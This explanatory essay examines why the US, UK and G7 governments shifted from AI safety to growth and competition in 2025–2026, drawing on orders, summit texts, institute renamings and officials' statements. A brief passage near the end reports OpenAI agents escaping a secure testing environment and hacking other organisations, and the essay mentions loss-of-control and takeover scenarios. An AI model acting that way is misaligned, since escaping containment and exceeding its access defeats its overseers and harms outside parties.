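# Why governments turned away from AI safety in 2025: the political and economic drivers

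## What changed in government AI policy in 2025

AI safety is work and policy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. It became a government concern in 2023. By the end of 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom and several allies had held summits on it and set up public bodies to test new AI models. The US president had also ordered companies to report the results of their own tests. In 2025, most of these governments turned to economic growth, faster adoption of AI and competition with other countries.

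Governments may have turned away from AI safety because their officials came to think serious harm was less likely or less severe. Or they may have deprioritised the risk, giving other aims more weight while still thinking it as large as ever, or without reassessing it. Both can produce the same speeches and press releases, so this section starts with what governments did. It treats the statements they signed, the institutions they ran and the rules they enforced separately, because these changed by very different amounts.

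### The starting point

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order binds federal agencies, but the next president can cancel it with a signature. The order's strictest provision covered frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents wide powers over industry, to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, how they guarded it against theft, and what their safety tests had found. Few if any models had reached that threshold by then.

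Most of Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with other matters. In it, Biden warned against AI that worsens job quality or encourages undue surveillance of workers, and tied AI policy to his administration's commitment to equity. The founding American document on "safe" AI therefore already combined two rather separate agendas, one about dangerous capabilities and one about fairness.

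Two days later the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, were set up in the same weeks. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the British one to a taskforce that the government had given £100 million earlier in the year. The United States launched its own in November 2023. Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans to follow, and in autumn 2024 the American government brought the institutes together in an international network that also included Australia, France and the European Union.

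The Group of Seven (G7), a group of large, rich democracies, meanwhile wrote a code of conduct for AI developers, which included advice on testing models for biological threats and the ability to copy themselves. Companies did not have to follow the code or give the AI safety institutes access to their models, and the institutes could not block a release. Biden's reporting requirement was the main exception in an otherwise voluntary system, which limited how much governments could dismantle in 2025.

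### The words

The change is easiest to see in the documents leaders signed. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) pointed out in a comparison of the summits that the words "risk" and "safety" recur in the Bletchley declaration. The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 contains neither word. Its nearest equivalent is a remark that "potential security aspects remain important".

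At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments widened the agenda to the use of AI across whole economies, but leading AI companies also agreed to voluntary safety commitments. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) counts those commitments among the high points of the earlier period. France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Most main-stage announcements were spending plans, including a French commitment of €109 billion.

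The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and Planet". That refusal does not clearly mark a turn away from AI safety. Kraus describes the text as a statement on AI ethics, so refusing to sign it was different from rejecting another Bletchley Declaration. CEPA reports that the two governments thought the statement would slow innovation and did not do enough on security, and the second complaint is compatible with continued concern about dangerous AI. The American attitude was clearer from Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, in which he derided "hand-wringing about safety".

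Four months later, the G7 leaders met in Alberta and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus found that it never uses the word "safety". The "risks" it describes are "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", meaning the danger of getting too little AI. The leaders also expressed concern about power grids. The statement does not mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological attacks, though both were familiar topics by then. Shamir and Khullar note how often it uses the words "growth", "prosperity" and "competitiveness".

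The G7's 2025 statement on AI gave safety less attention than its leaders had given it even in 2018, so it was more than a return to the group's position before 2023. Kraus calls the G7's path a full circle, because its ministers wrote in 2017 that AI would bring "immense benefits" and its innovation ministers stressed growth and adoption in 2018. But the leaders' 2018 statement on AI also listed security, safety, liability and potential misuse among the things that industry should address.

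Word counts are limited evidence. Kraus and CEPA report zeros for two late texts but give no figures for Seoul or Paris, so the counts show where the change began and ended but not how quickly it happened. Host governments also shape these documents, and India had its own reasons to talk about access and development. The Delhi declaration was bound to be mild because some 91 countries accepted it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and China. CEPA thinks the text is deliberately loose, with no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

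The same shift occurred outside the summits, which makes it harder to attribute to their hosts. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies signed a pledge to protect elections from AI-generated deception. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no effort to replace it at the 2025 conference. In 2025, NATO's members adopted a plan to bring in new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks" to do so.

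### The institutions

Britain was the first to act, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. In *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, Fuelle and Lang (2025) interpret this as a move towards national security and away from existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). But the institute ruled out something narrower. According to Kraus, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", reversing a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation. This evidence suggests that Britain dropped its fairness agenda but kept its work on dangerous capabilities.

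The United States followed on 3 June 2025 (ASME, *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, 2025), renaming its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the standards had always been voluntary. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as more or less unchanged, since it would still evaluate models, write guidance and make testing agreements with companies.

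Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that, the week before the name change, officials planned to keep "Safety" in the name, and an early draft of the press release gave the institute largely the same responsibilities. This suggests that the word was dropped late and most of the institute's work was left unchanged.

Some of CAISI's work changed. Kraus points to its new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In March 2026, CAISI's chief of staff gave an official advisory committee a slide deck listing five focus areas (NIST, 2026): spreading AI through the US economy, shaping conditions abroad for American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list does not explicitly include testing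 American models for dangerous abilities.

The second American renaming came in September 2026 and has little to do with safety. President Donald Trump signed an order directing the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) gives the order's number as 14434. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that, for now, the new term legally covers exactly the same technologies as the old one. Under the order, CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The duties listed on NIST's current page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, include evaluating AI for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity,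 and chemical weapons". It is unclear whether loss of control counts as a demonstrable risk.

Funding and staffing are a better guide to a government's priorities than the names of its agencies. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Both bodies have dropped "safety" from their names, so the renaming cannot explain the funding gap. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the American centre and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. All six teams listed on NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page were closed to applicants at the end of September.

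Control over the centre is also shifting. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Two former officials told AP in November that staff had begun to report there informally. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please industry, while others expect the centre to gain standing and perhaps a bigger budget. NIST has issued guidance under the centre's newest name on handling incidents during training and testing, so AP's statement that the centre has stopped publishing its research is a little too strong. The more serious gap is the missing reports on how safely particular systems performed, which Congress began asking about in August.

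### The binding rules

Trump made a clear but small break with Biden's AI policy on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when he revoked Executive Order 14110 and ended its requirement to report safety tests. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous executive order", which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing "radical left-wing ideas" (The National, 2026).

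Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered American dominance in AI. It also commissioned an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July. Fuelle and Lang describe the approach as treating deregulation as essential to leadership. Even so, FedScoop found a good deal of continuity, for example in the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI and in the plan to put data centres on federal land.

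Britain had no comparable reporting duty to revoke, but its government kept delaying a promised AI bill while it published an AI Opportunities Action Plan. Elsewhere, too, governments mostly postponed rules or abandoned them in draft, as when the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability. The US Congress considered overriding state laws, known as preemption, without any federal AI law to replace them. Of the national rules in force on frontier models in the two leading countries, the turn removed only one, a reporting duty that had lasted less than fifteen months.

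The testing bodies survived in both countries, and leading American companies still let CAISI evaluate their most capable models before release. Some state laws also survived. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York and Illinois have copied it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

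### Three years in order

Several conditions behind the turn changed during 2026, so the dates below run past 2025. In June Trump signed Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), in which he again rejected "overly burdensome regulation" but wrote that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. Technology executives signed a voluntary safety accord in September (Indian Defense News, *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand*, 2026). Trump then set up a federal task force (Riley, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, 2026). His party lost Congress in November.

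| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | UK hosts the Bletchley summit, two days after Biden signs Order 14110 | Kraus |
| November 2023 | United States launches its AI Safety Institute | Kraus |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit; AI companies make voluntary safety commitments | Shamir and Khullar |
| Autumn 2024 | United States announces an international network of institutes | Kraus |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 and signs Order 14179 | Fuelle and Lang |
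| February 2025 | United States and UK refuse to sign the Paris statement | CEPA |
| February 2025 | UK institute swaps "Safety" for "Security" in its name | Fuelle and Lang |
| 3 June 2025 | US institute becomes CAISI | ASME |
| June 2025 | G7 leaders issue the Statement on AI for Prosperity | Kraus |
| February 2026 | Delhi declaration omits "risk" and "safety" | CEPA |
| May 2026 | NIST renames its AI consortium of outside organisations | The National |
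| June 2026 | Trump signs Order 14409 on AI innovation and security | White House |
| September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence"; CAISI becomes CAISSI | The Vanguard USA |
| September 2026 | Technology executives sign the voluntary White House accord | Indian Defense News |
| October 2026 | Trump launches the Super Intelligence Force | Riley |
| November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in Congress | WilmerHale |
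| November 2026 | AP reports that CAISSI staff informally answer to the White House | AP |

### What the rival explanations predict

Kraus names the Trump administration's influence as the main cause, alongside geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success. He adds that Trump cannot fully explain the turn away from AI safety, because France was already resisting European rules on general-purpose AI in late 2023. This is a good way to test an explanation, which should have falsifiable implications about when the turn began, where it happened and what would reverse it.

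Timing alone can't distinguish all the explanations for the change. A new governing party, its donors and its advisers all arrived in Washington in January 2025, so explanations based on any of them fit that month about equally well. Later events can help separate them, since an adviser can resign or a donor can change sides while the party stays in power. Changed beliefs and fading attention are also hard to tell apart, because both imply that a serious accident would bring governments back to the subject. Official risk assessments written before any accident should differ, however. They should have grown milder if beliefs changed, whereas if attention merely faded, they should look much as they did in 2023 but have fewer ministers as readers.

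Partisan coding, one of the explanations in the table, happens when people come to see a policy as belonging to one party and judge it by who supports it. Another explanation involves effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Its donors paid for much early work on AI risk. Several of the explanations in the table could be true at once.

| Explanation | When the turn should begin | Where it should happen | What should reverse it |
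|---|---|---|---|
| Officials came to think the risk smaller | After new evidence that models were less dangerous than feared | Wherever officials saw that evidence, whichever party governed | Evidence of danger, with no change of government needed |
| Partisan coding of AI safety as Democratic | After Biden's order of October 2023, with policy changing once Republicans took office | Mainly the United States, and there along party lines | A Democratic victory, or Republican leaders taking up the cause |
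| Backlash against effective altruism | Once the movement's role in AI policy became a public controversy | Where people with ties to it had advised governments | Safety advocates without those ties winning officials' trust |
| Technology-industry money | As donations and lobbying grew, from the 2024 campaign on | Where politicians depend on private donors, above all the United States | Donors splitting, or asking for rules themselves |
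| Venture capitalists as White House advisers | On their appointment, around January 2025 | The US federal government, on the matters they handled | Their departure |
| Rivalry with China | After signs that China was catching up, such as the DeepSeek model of January 2025 | The United States first, then close allies | A US–China agreement, or a secure American lead |
| Pressure for economic growth | When growth was weak and AI investment was on offer, whoever held the White House | Slow-growing economies competing for investment, under left and right alike | AI failing to deliver growth, or its costs angering voters |
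| Fading attention to a catastrophe that had not happened | Gradually, after the alarm of 2023 | Every country that had shared the alarm | A visible accident that puts the risk back in the news |

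## The move towards competitiveness in Biden's last year

If American policy had already turned from safety to competition under Biden, the party, donors and advisers that arrived with Trump explain much less of the change. Biden's officials may have put the race with China first by the end of 2024, in which case Trump only removed what was left of the safety agenda. Or they may have treated safety as necessary for staying ahead, which would make 2025 a real break from Biden's policy.

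The requirements Biden's officials placed on companies are better evidence of whether their priorities shifted towards competitiveness than their speeches, which usually promised both leadership and safety. These requirements are especially informative where companies wanted something from the government and officials could ask for safety work in return.

The Biden administration was already racing with China when it added most of its safety policy in 2023. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, recalls that a small White House group spent 2021 and 2022 preparing export controls to limit sales of advanced chips to China. The administration introduced them in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and a year before the Bletchley summit. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a speech that September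 about keeping as large a lead as possible in certain technologies.

### The Senate roadmap and California's veto

In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of two senators from each party, published a plan for AI legislation titled *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had launched the project almost a year earlier as the "SAFE Innovation Framework". In the plan, the senators promised to harness AI's full potential while minimising its risks "in the near and long term".

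The 31-page roadmap did not propose or even consider a comprehensive AI law, according to *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024). The senators did set a funding target of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. FedScoop traced that figure to the National Security Commission on AI, a panel of people from industry and academia that reported in 2021. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found minimal calls for explicit guardrails. The senators mostly asked committees to examine how existing regulations could apply to AI, and they supported a federal privacy law.

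The roadmap added no safety duties, and Congress had not passed any that it could loosen. It didn't produce the money quickly either. Five months later, Sullivan complained that federal funding for non-defence research had fallen significantly that year. The roadmap changed little, but it is decent evidence of what senators in both parties wanted most.

California came much closer to regulating AI when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes and be able to turn off models they controlled (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). They would also have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, staunchly resisted the bill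 (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict standards even when it performed the most basic functions. He also worried about curtailing innovation, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he also wrote, "Safety protocols must be adopted", and said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

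The argument about thresholds is a weak reason for vetoing SB 1047. If small models can be dangerous too, the bill covered too few models, and the veto left all of them without its rules. Newsom also did not stick to the argument when he signed SB 53 a year later, because that law too uses computing power to determine which developers it covers. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less of developers, since it relies on disclosure and has no shutdown requirement. This suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to Newsom than where the threshold lay.

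Governor Newsom's veto is also poor evidence of the White House's views. He did, however, cite Biden's AI Safety Institute as an example of the approach he preferred, because it was developing guidance to guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety". NIST still uses similar wording under Trump.

### The National Security Memorandum

Biden signed the National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election. According to CSIS's guide, *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, Executive Order 14110 had required the memorandum, which ran to nearly 40 pages. The day before the signing, an official said in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024) that the aim was to keep America's edge over its rivals while building safeguards that would preserve public trust. Castro (2024),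 in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, took the memorandum as proof that the administration was serious about the threat of losing the AI race.

Much of the text supports Castro's view. Biden warned in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the country could lose ground to "strategic competitors" if it did not act with "responsible speed". He made admitting skilled foreign AI workers a national security priority. He told his staff to streamline permits for data centres and the power lines that serve them, and gave defence and intelligence officials 30 days to form a working group on buying AI. Because of concerns about spying, he also ordered a review of how well the intelligence agencies identified foreign threats to American AI.

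Most of this would fit in Trump's AI Action Plan. But Biden also gave the AI Safety Institute a detailed testing programme. Within 180 days it was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of cyber abilities, and the Energy Department would examine models for nuclear knowledge. Each year the institute would send the president a summary of its findings.

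The institute's work was also meant to cover discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate, so the memorandum kept Order 14110's fairness agenda too.

These duties applied only to government agencies, however, and testing stayed voluntary for companies. If the institute found that a model could significantly harm public safety, it was to inform the developer and pass on any recommendations. Order 14110's reporting rule therefore remained the main federal safety requirement for frontier developers.

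The deadlines also fell after Biden left office, so only the next administration could carry out the programme his officials had written. The 180 days ran out on 22 April 2025, and the institute's first report was due on 21 July. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Buchanan admitted that there had been little time to build on the memorandum's offer to help AI companies with security.

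### Two ways of connecting safety and the lead

Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, gave the clearest argument that safety and speed go together. His main message to the military and intelligence officers in his audience was that they had to adopt AI faster. He warned that America might have the best models and still lose to a rival that put its own to use sooner. But he also argued that testing AI systems would speed adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. His example was the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster.

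The railway argument is plausible for adoption. An officer who doesn't know when a system will fail has good reason not to rely on it, and testing can reduce that uncertainty. The argument is weaker for development, because a company trying to release a more capable model before its competitors loses time if it has to wait for a test, even if the test later makes its customers more confident. Sullivan did not say what should happen when testing would delay a release, and because testing was voluntary, the administration never had to decide.

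Buchanan argued that a country has to lead in AI before it can make the technology safe, whereas Sullivan had argued that safety helps a country lead. Speaking to Klein in March 2025, Buchanan quoted President Kennedy's claim that only a position of "preeminence" would let the United States help decide whether space became peaceful or a theatre of war. He thought the same was true of AI. On this view, even someone sincerely worried about the risks should put the lead first whenever it conflicts with safety, because a country that falls behind also loses its influence over safety.

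ChinaTalk's interview with Buchanan, recorded in late 2025, supports this. He called his position on chip controls "maximalist" but said that a lead in computing power only gives the country time, and that if it wastes that time, "we get zero points". In this context, he meant using the time to get AI into military and intelligence work, because he feared that America would invent the technology and others would learn to fight with it, as Germany did with the tank.

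### From December to January

On 17 December 2024 a bipartisan task force of 24 members of the House of Representatives, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, published its own report. Its stated aim was to keep America in the lead on responsible AI innovation while considering what guardrails might be needed. The members wanted existing agencies to regulate AI sector by sector and Congress to legislate in small steps. Like the senators, they neither added nor removed safety duties. They discussed preemption of state laws as a tool Congress could use, but recommended studying existing AI regulations. By May 2025 the House had voted to suspend most state AI laws for ten years.

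Biden's last two measures had more force. On 13 January 2025, the Commerce Department announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on chip exports worldwide. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced American chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off. All other countries faced quotas, which were looser for companies whose data centres met strict security standards. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models.

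Sullivan had previewed this approach in October with the slogan "Protect and promote". He explained more of his reasoning in *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded about a week after Trump published his Action Plan in July 2025. He wanted the world to run on American chips, and was happy to sell them to Gulf states that could stop them from reaching China. But he also wanted to limit how many those states could buy, so that companies would train the most powerful models in the United States.

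The rule added binding duties on who could hold chips and models and how well they had to guard them, but it did not require anyone to test what a model could do. It is therefore good evidence that Biden's officials were willing to regulate industry heavily to protect the US lead, but much weaker evidence that they would have done so to prevent an accident. Trump's Commerce Department dropped the rule in May, before most of its requirements took effect.

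Biden's infrastructure order of 14 January offered companies federal land for very large AI data centres. In October Sullivan had warned that America risked falling behind unless it quickly added tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power, and the order was meant to help supply it. In return for the land, companies had to pay the full cost, bring clean electricity, meet security standards and cooperate in evaluations of the national security risks of models developed on the sites. Officials who cared only about speed would have had little reason to ask for safety work in exchange for something AI companies badly wanted. In July, Trump revoked the order and issued another that still offered federal land but did not require the evaluations.

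### How much Trump kept

The former officials saw a lot of continuity. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said that Trump had not discarded the memorandum and that the Action Plan reflected a bipartisan consensus on several critical points. He praised its section on biological risks, including a proposal, which Biden had also made, to screen orders for synthetic DNA. His main complaint was that Trump was selling chips to China while promising to deny it computing power. The former officials had an interest in finding their own ideas in a successor's plan, but these overlaps are specific and can be checked.

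| Policy | Biden, by January 2025 | Trump, in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence use of AI | Ordered faster adoption | Kept the aim |
| Data centres on federal land | Offered sites, with model evaluations as a condition | Offered sites without that condition |
| Pre-release testing of frontier models | Voluntary, through the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary, through the renamed centre |
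| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Included it in Order 14110 | Proposed it again in the Action Plan |
| Chip exports | Issued a worldwide rule | Withdrew the rule but kept older controls |
| Bias and discrimination | Included them in voluntary testing | Sought to remove diversity from NIST's risk guidance |
| Companies' safety reports | Kept them mandatory | Ended the requirement |

The main argument that Biden had already put the race first is that he asked little of companies. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Klein asked Buchanan why almost everything was voluntary if the technology was so momentous. Buchanan replied that a government can see something coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027. He said the administration had built institutions, such as the AI Safety Institute, so that the next team could decide how much to regulate. That is a fair defence of waiting,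 but because the administration waited, nobody can know whether its officials would have slowed down a leading American company.

The reporting rule and the conditions on federal land are the best evidence that Biden had not turned away from safety. He kept the reporting rule in force until he left office and added the land conditions in his final week. None of his federal measures in this period loosened a safety requirement. He made safety work a condition of some government help but never of releasing a model, and Trump later removed the condition on government help.

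Trump's donors and advisers can't be the reason for the goal of beating China, the push for data centres or the wish for faster military adoption of AI, because all three were in place before they arrived. They could still explain why Trump kept the help for industry and dropped the conditions.

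## Whether officials lowered their estimate of the risk or only its priority

Trump's officials may have dropped Biden's conditions on AI companies because they thought a catastrophe was unlikely, or because they thought the conditions cost too much. A simple decision rule helps to separate these reasons. A government that weighs costs against benefits should adopt a safety measure if

p × L × r > c

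Here p is the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and c is the cost of the measure, including whatever the country loses by developing AI more slowly.

Officials can scrap a safety requirement without lowering their estimate of the risk. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% probability and would do $10 trillion of damage, and mandatory testing would remove 10% of the risk. The expected benefit of testing is $10 billion, so it is worth requiring if it costs $5 billion. If new evidence lowers the probability to 0.1%, the benefit drops to $1 billion and testing is no longer worth it. Testing also stops being worth it if officials still put the probability at 1% but decide that the real cost is $50 billion, perhaps because a rival country would get ahead.

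Testing is worthwhile when p is greater than c ÷ (L × r). In the example, that threshold is 0.5% if testing costs $5 billion and 5% if it costs $50 billion. New evidence of danger can therefore raise officials' estimate of the risk without changing their policy. Officials who believe testing costs $50 billion would still refuse to require it if their estimate of the probability rose from 1% to 4%.

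Officials can also doubt that a measure would work. If foreign companies would build the same dangerous systems anyway, American testing might remove only 4% of the risk. The testing would then be worth $4 billion, slightly less than it costs.

Officials rarely have a single figure for p, either. Someone who finds 0.1% and 1% equally plausible should use the average, 0.55%, which gives testing a benefit of $5.5 billion, just above its $5 billion cost. Someone who wants proof of danger before regulating will in effect use 0.1% and reject testing. These two people could agree about the evidence and still disagree about how to act when they are unsure.

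Probably no government did this calculation, and nobody can put a credible dollar figure on human extinction. The rule is useful only for sorting the reasons officials gave. It has to be applied to one kind of harm at a time, since an official can worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks while dismissing the idea of AI taking over the world.

A new administration can be less worried about AI risk than the last one without anyone having changed their mind, because an election can replace officials who worried with people who never did. In that case, the turn away from AI safety should follow elections, whereas a change of mind among sitting officials should follow new evidence.

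| Statement | Term it mainly changes | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Vance in Paris, February 2025 | Raises c and lowers r | A new official |
| Peter Kyle on the British institute, February 2025 | None, but narrows the harms that count | A minister in office since July 2024 |
| Ursula von der Leyen on human-level AI, May 2025 | Raises p, if anything | The same Commission president as in 2023 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Raises c and leaves p alone | New officials |
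| David Sacks on predictions of doom, August 2025 | Lowers p | A new official |
| Trump on the "hoax", September 2026 | Lowers p and raises c | The president who revoked Biden's order |

### Vance in Paris and afterwards

Vance's speech at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 was mostly about the harm regulation could do to the AI industry. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, and that he believed "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025) report in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* that he compared AI to the steam engine and warned that overregulation would deter innovators from taking necessary risks.

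R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed Vance's speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, which holds that regulators should restrict a technology until it is shown to be safe. People can reject that principle and still think the technology is just as dangerous, because the principle concerns who has to prove that a technology is safe or unsafe.

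Vance also distrusted companies that asked for rules. He said in lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025) that when a "massive incumbent" requests safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. If his suspicion was right, such rules would remove little risk and mainly burden smaller competitors. That argument would hold even if the danger were large.

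Near the end, Vance told a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, which he called dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones. He then said his position did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", a remark also quoted in Hodges (2025), *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. He added that focus mattered and that governments had to focus on the opportunity now. This is very close to the definition of a deprioritised risk.

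Politicians often add a reassuring sentence to protect themselves, so a single one is weak evidence. Vance's choice of which risks to deny is more informative. He promised that AI would "never replace human beings" in jobs, but he didn't say that catastrophes were unlikely, even though his audience had been discussing them since Bletchley.

Vance also promised to protect American AI from "theft and misuse", according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities*. In *Emergency blog post*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought that security might last longer politically than safety, which had acquired a bad reputation in some circles. Security in this sense means keeping models away from thieves and hostile states, so it covers only part of AI safety and does little about a model that causes harm without an enemy's help.

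Vance's later interviews fit the same pattern. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according to Rodriguez and Cox. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He doubted that an American pause would remove the risk and worried about what the country would lose by pausing, but he did not dismiss the scenario.

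According to The Blaze, he told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that America was probably one or two years ahead of China in critical hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. He said that if China caught up, America might never regain its edge. Anyone who believes this will consider even a short delay very harmful.

### The Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more considered than a speech, and its passages on frontier AI do not lower the estimate of the risk. Trump's officials wrote that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They wanted CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for these dangers. They also thought dangerous abilities in American models were a preview of what America's adversaries would soon have.

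The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The officials proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead government research into understanding and controlling AI systems. Their main concern was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. They did not present loss of human control as a danger in its own right.

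The plan kept the misuse risks that Biden's officials had worried about but mostly left out loss of control. Trump's officials may have thought that risk negligible, or they may never have assessed it. The plan's many proposals for faster permits and fewer rules suggest that they disagreed with Biden mainly about the cost of regulation.

### Sacks's case that the predictions had failed

David Sacks made the clearest claim that the risk was lower. A venture capitalist, he was then Trump's AI adviser and had co-signed the plan's introduction. Less than three weeks after the plan was published, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

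Sacks argued that predictions of doom depended on a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced his argument in full. He wrote that this take-off was not happening, because the best models had similar scores on standard tests, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specialising in different tasks. He also thought that AI was "still at zero" in setting its own goals, because people had to prompt models heavily and check their work.

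Similar test scores were decent evidence that no single company had a runaway lead in August 2025. They were much weaker evidence about catastrophes in general, because all the companies could still be advancing quickly. Someone who wants help making a pathogen doesn't need a superintelligence, and several competing models give them more places to look for that help. Sacks welcomed open models that offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. Wider access to capable models is good for customers but may increase the risk of misuse.

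Later events have undermined Sacks's point about goals. By September 2026, OpenAI staff had described how the company's agents worked together to escape a secure testing environment and hack other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. But Sacks had written that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", which makes his post a provisional judgement about 2025.

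He thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance between corporations and the state that used AI for censorship and control, and that competition between five American companies made this less likely. He had either lowered his estimate of one danger or never believed in it, and he considered another more serious.

It is hard to treat the post as the cause of the turn, because Trump had revoked Biden's order in January, more than six months earlier. Sacks based his case on "the latest releases" of models, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that week, was not available to policymakers in January. He may have held the same view before he took office, but in that case the evidence of 2025 only confirmed it.

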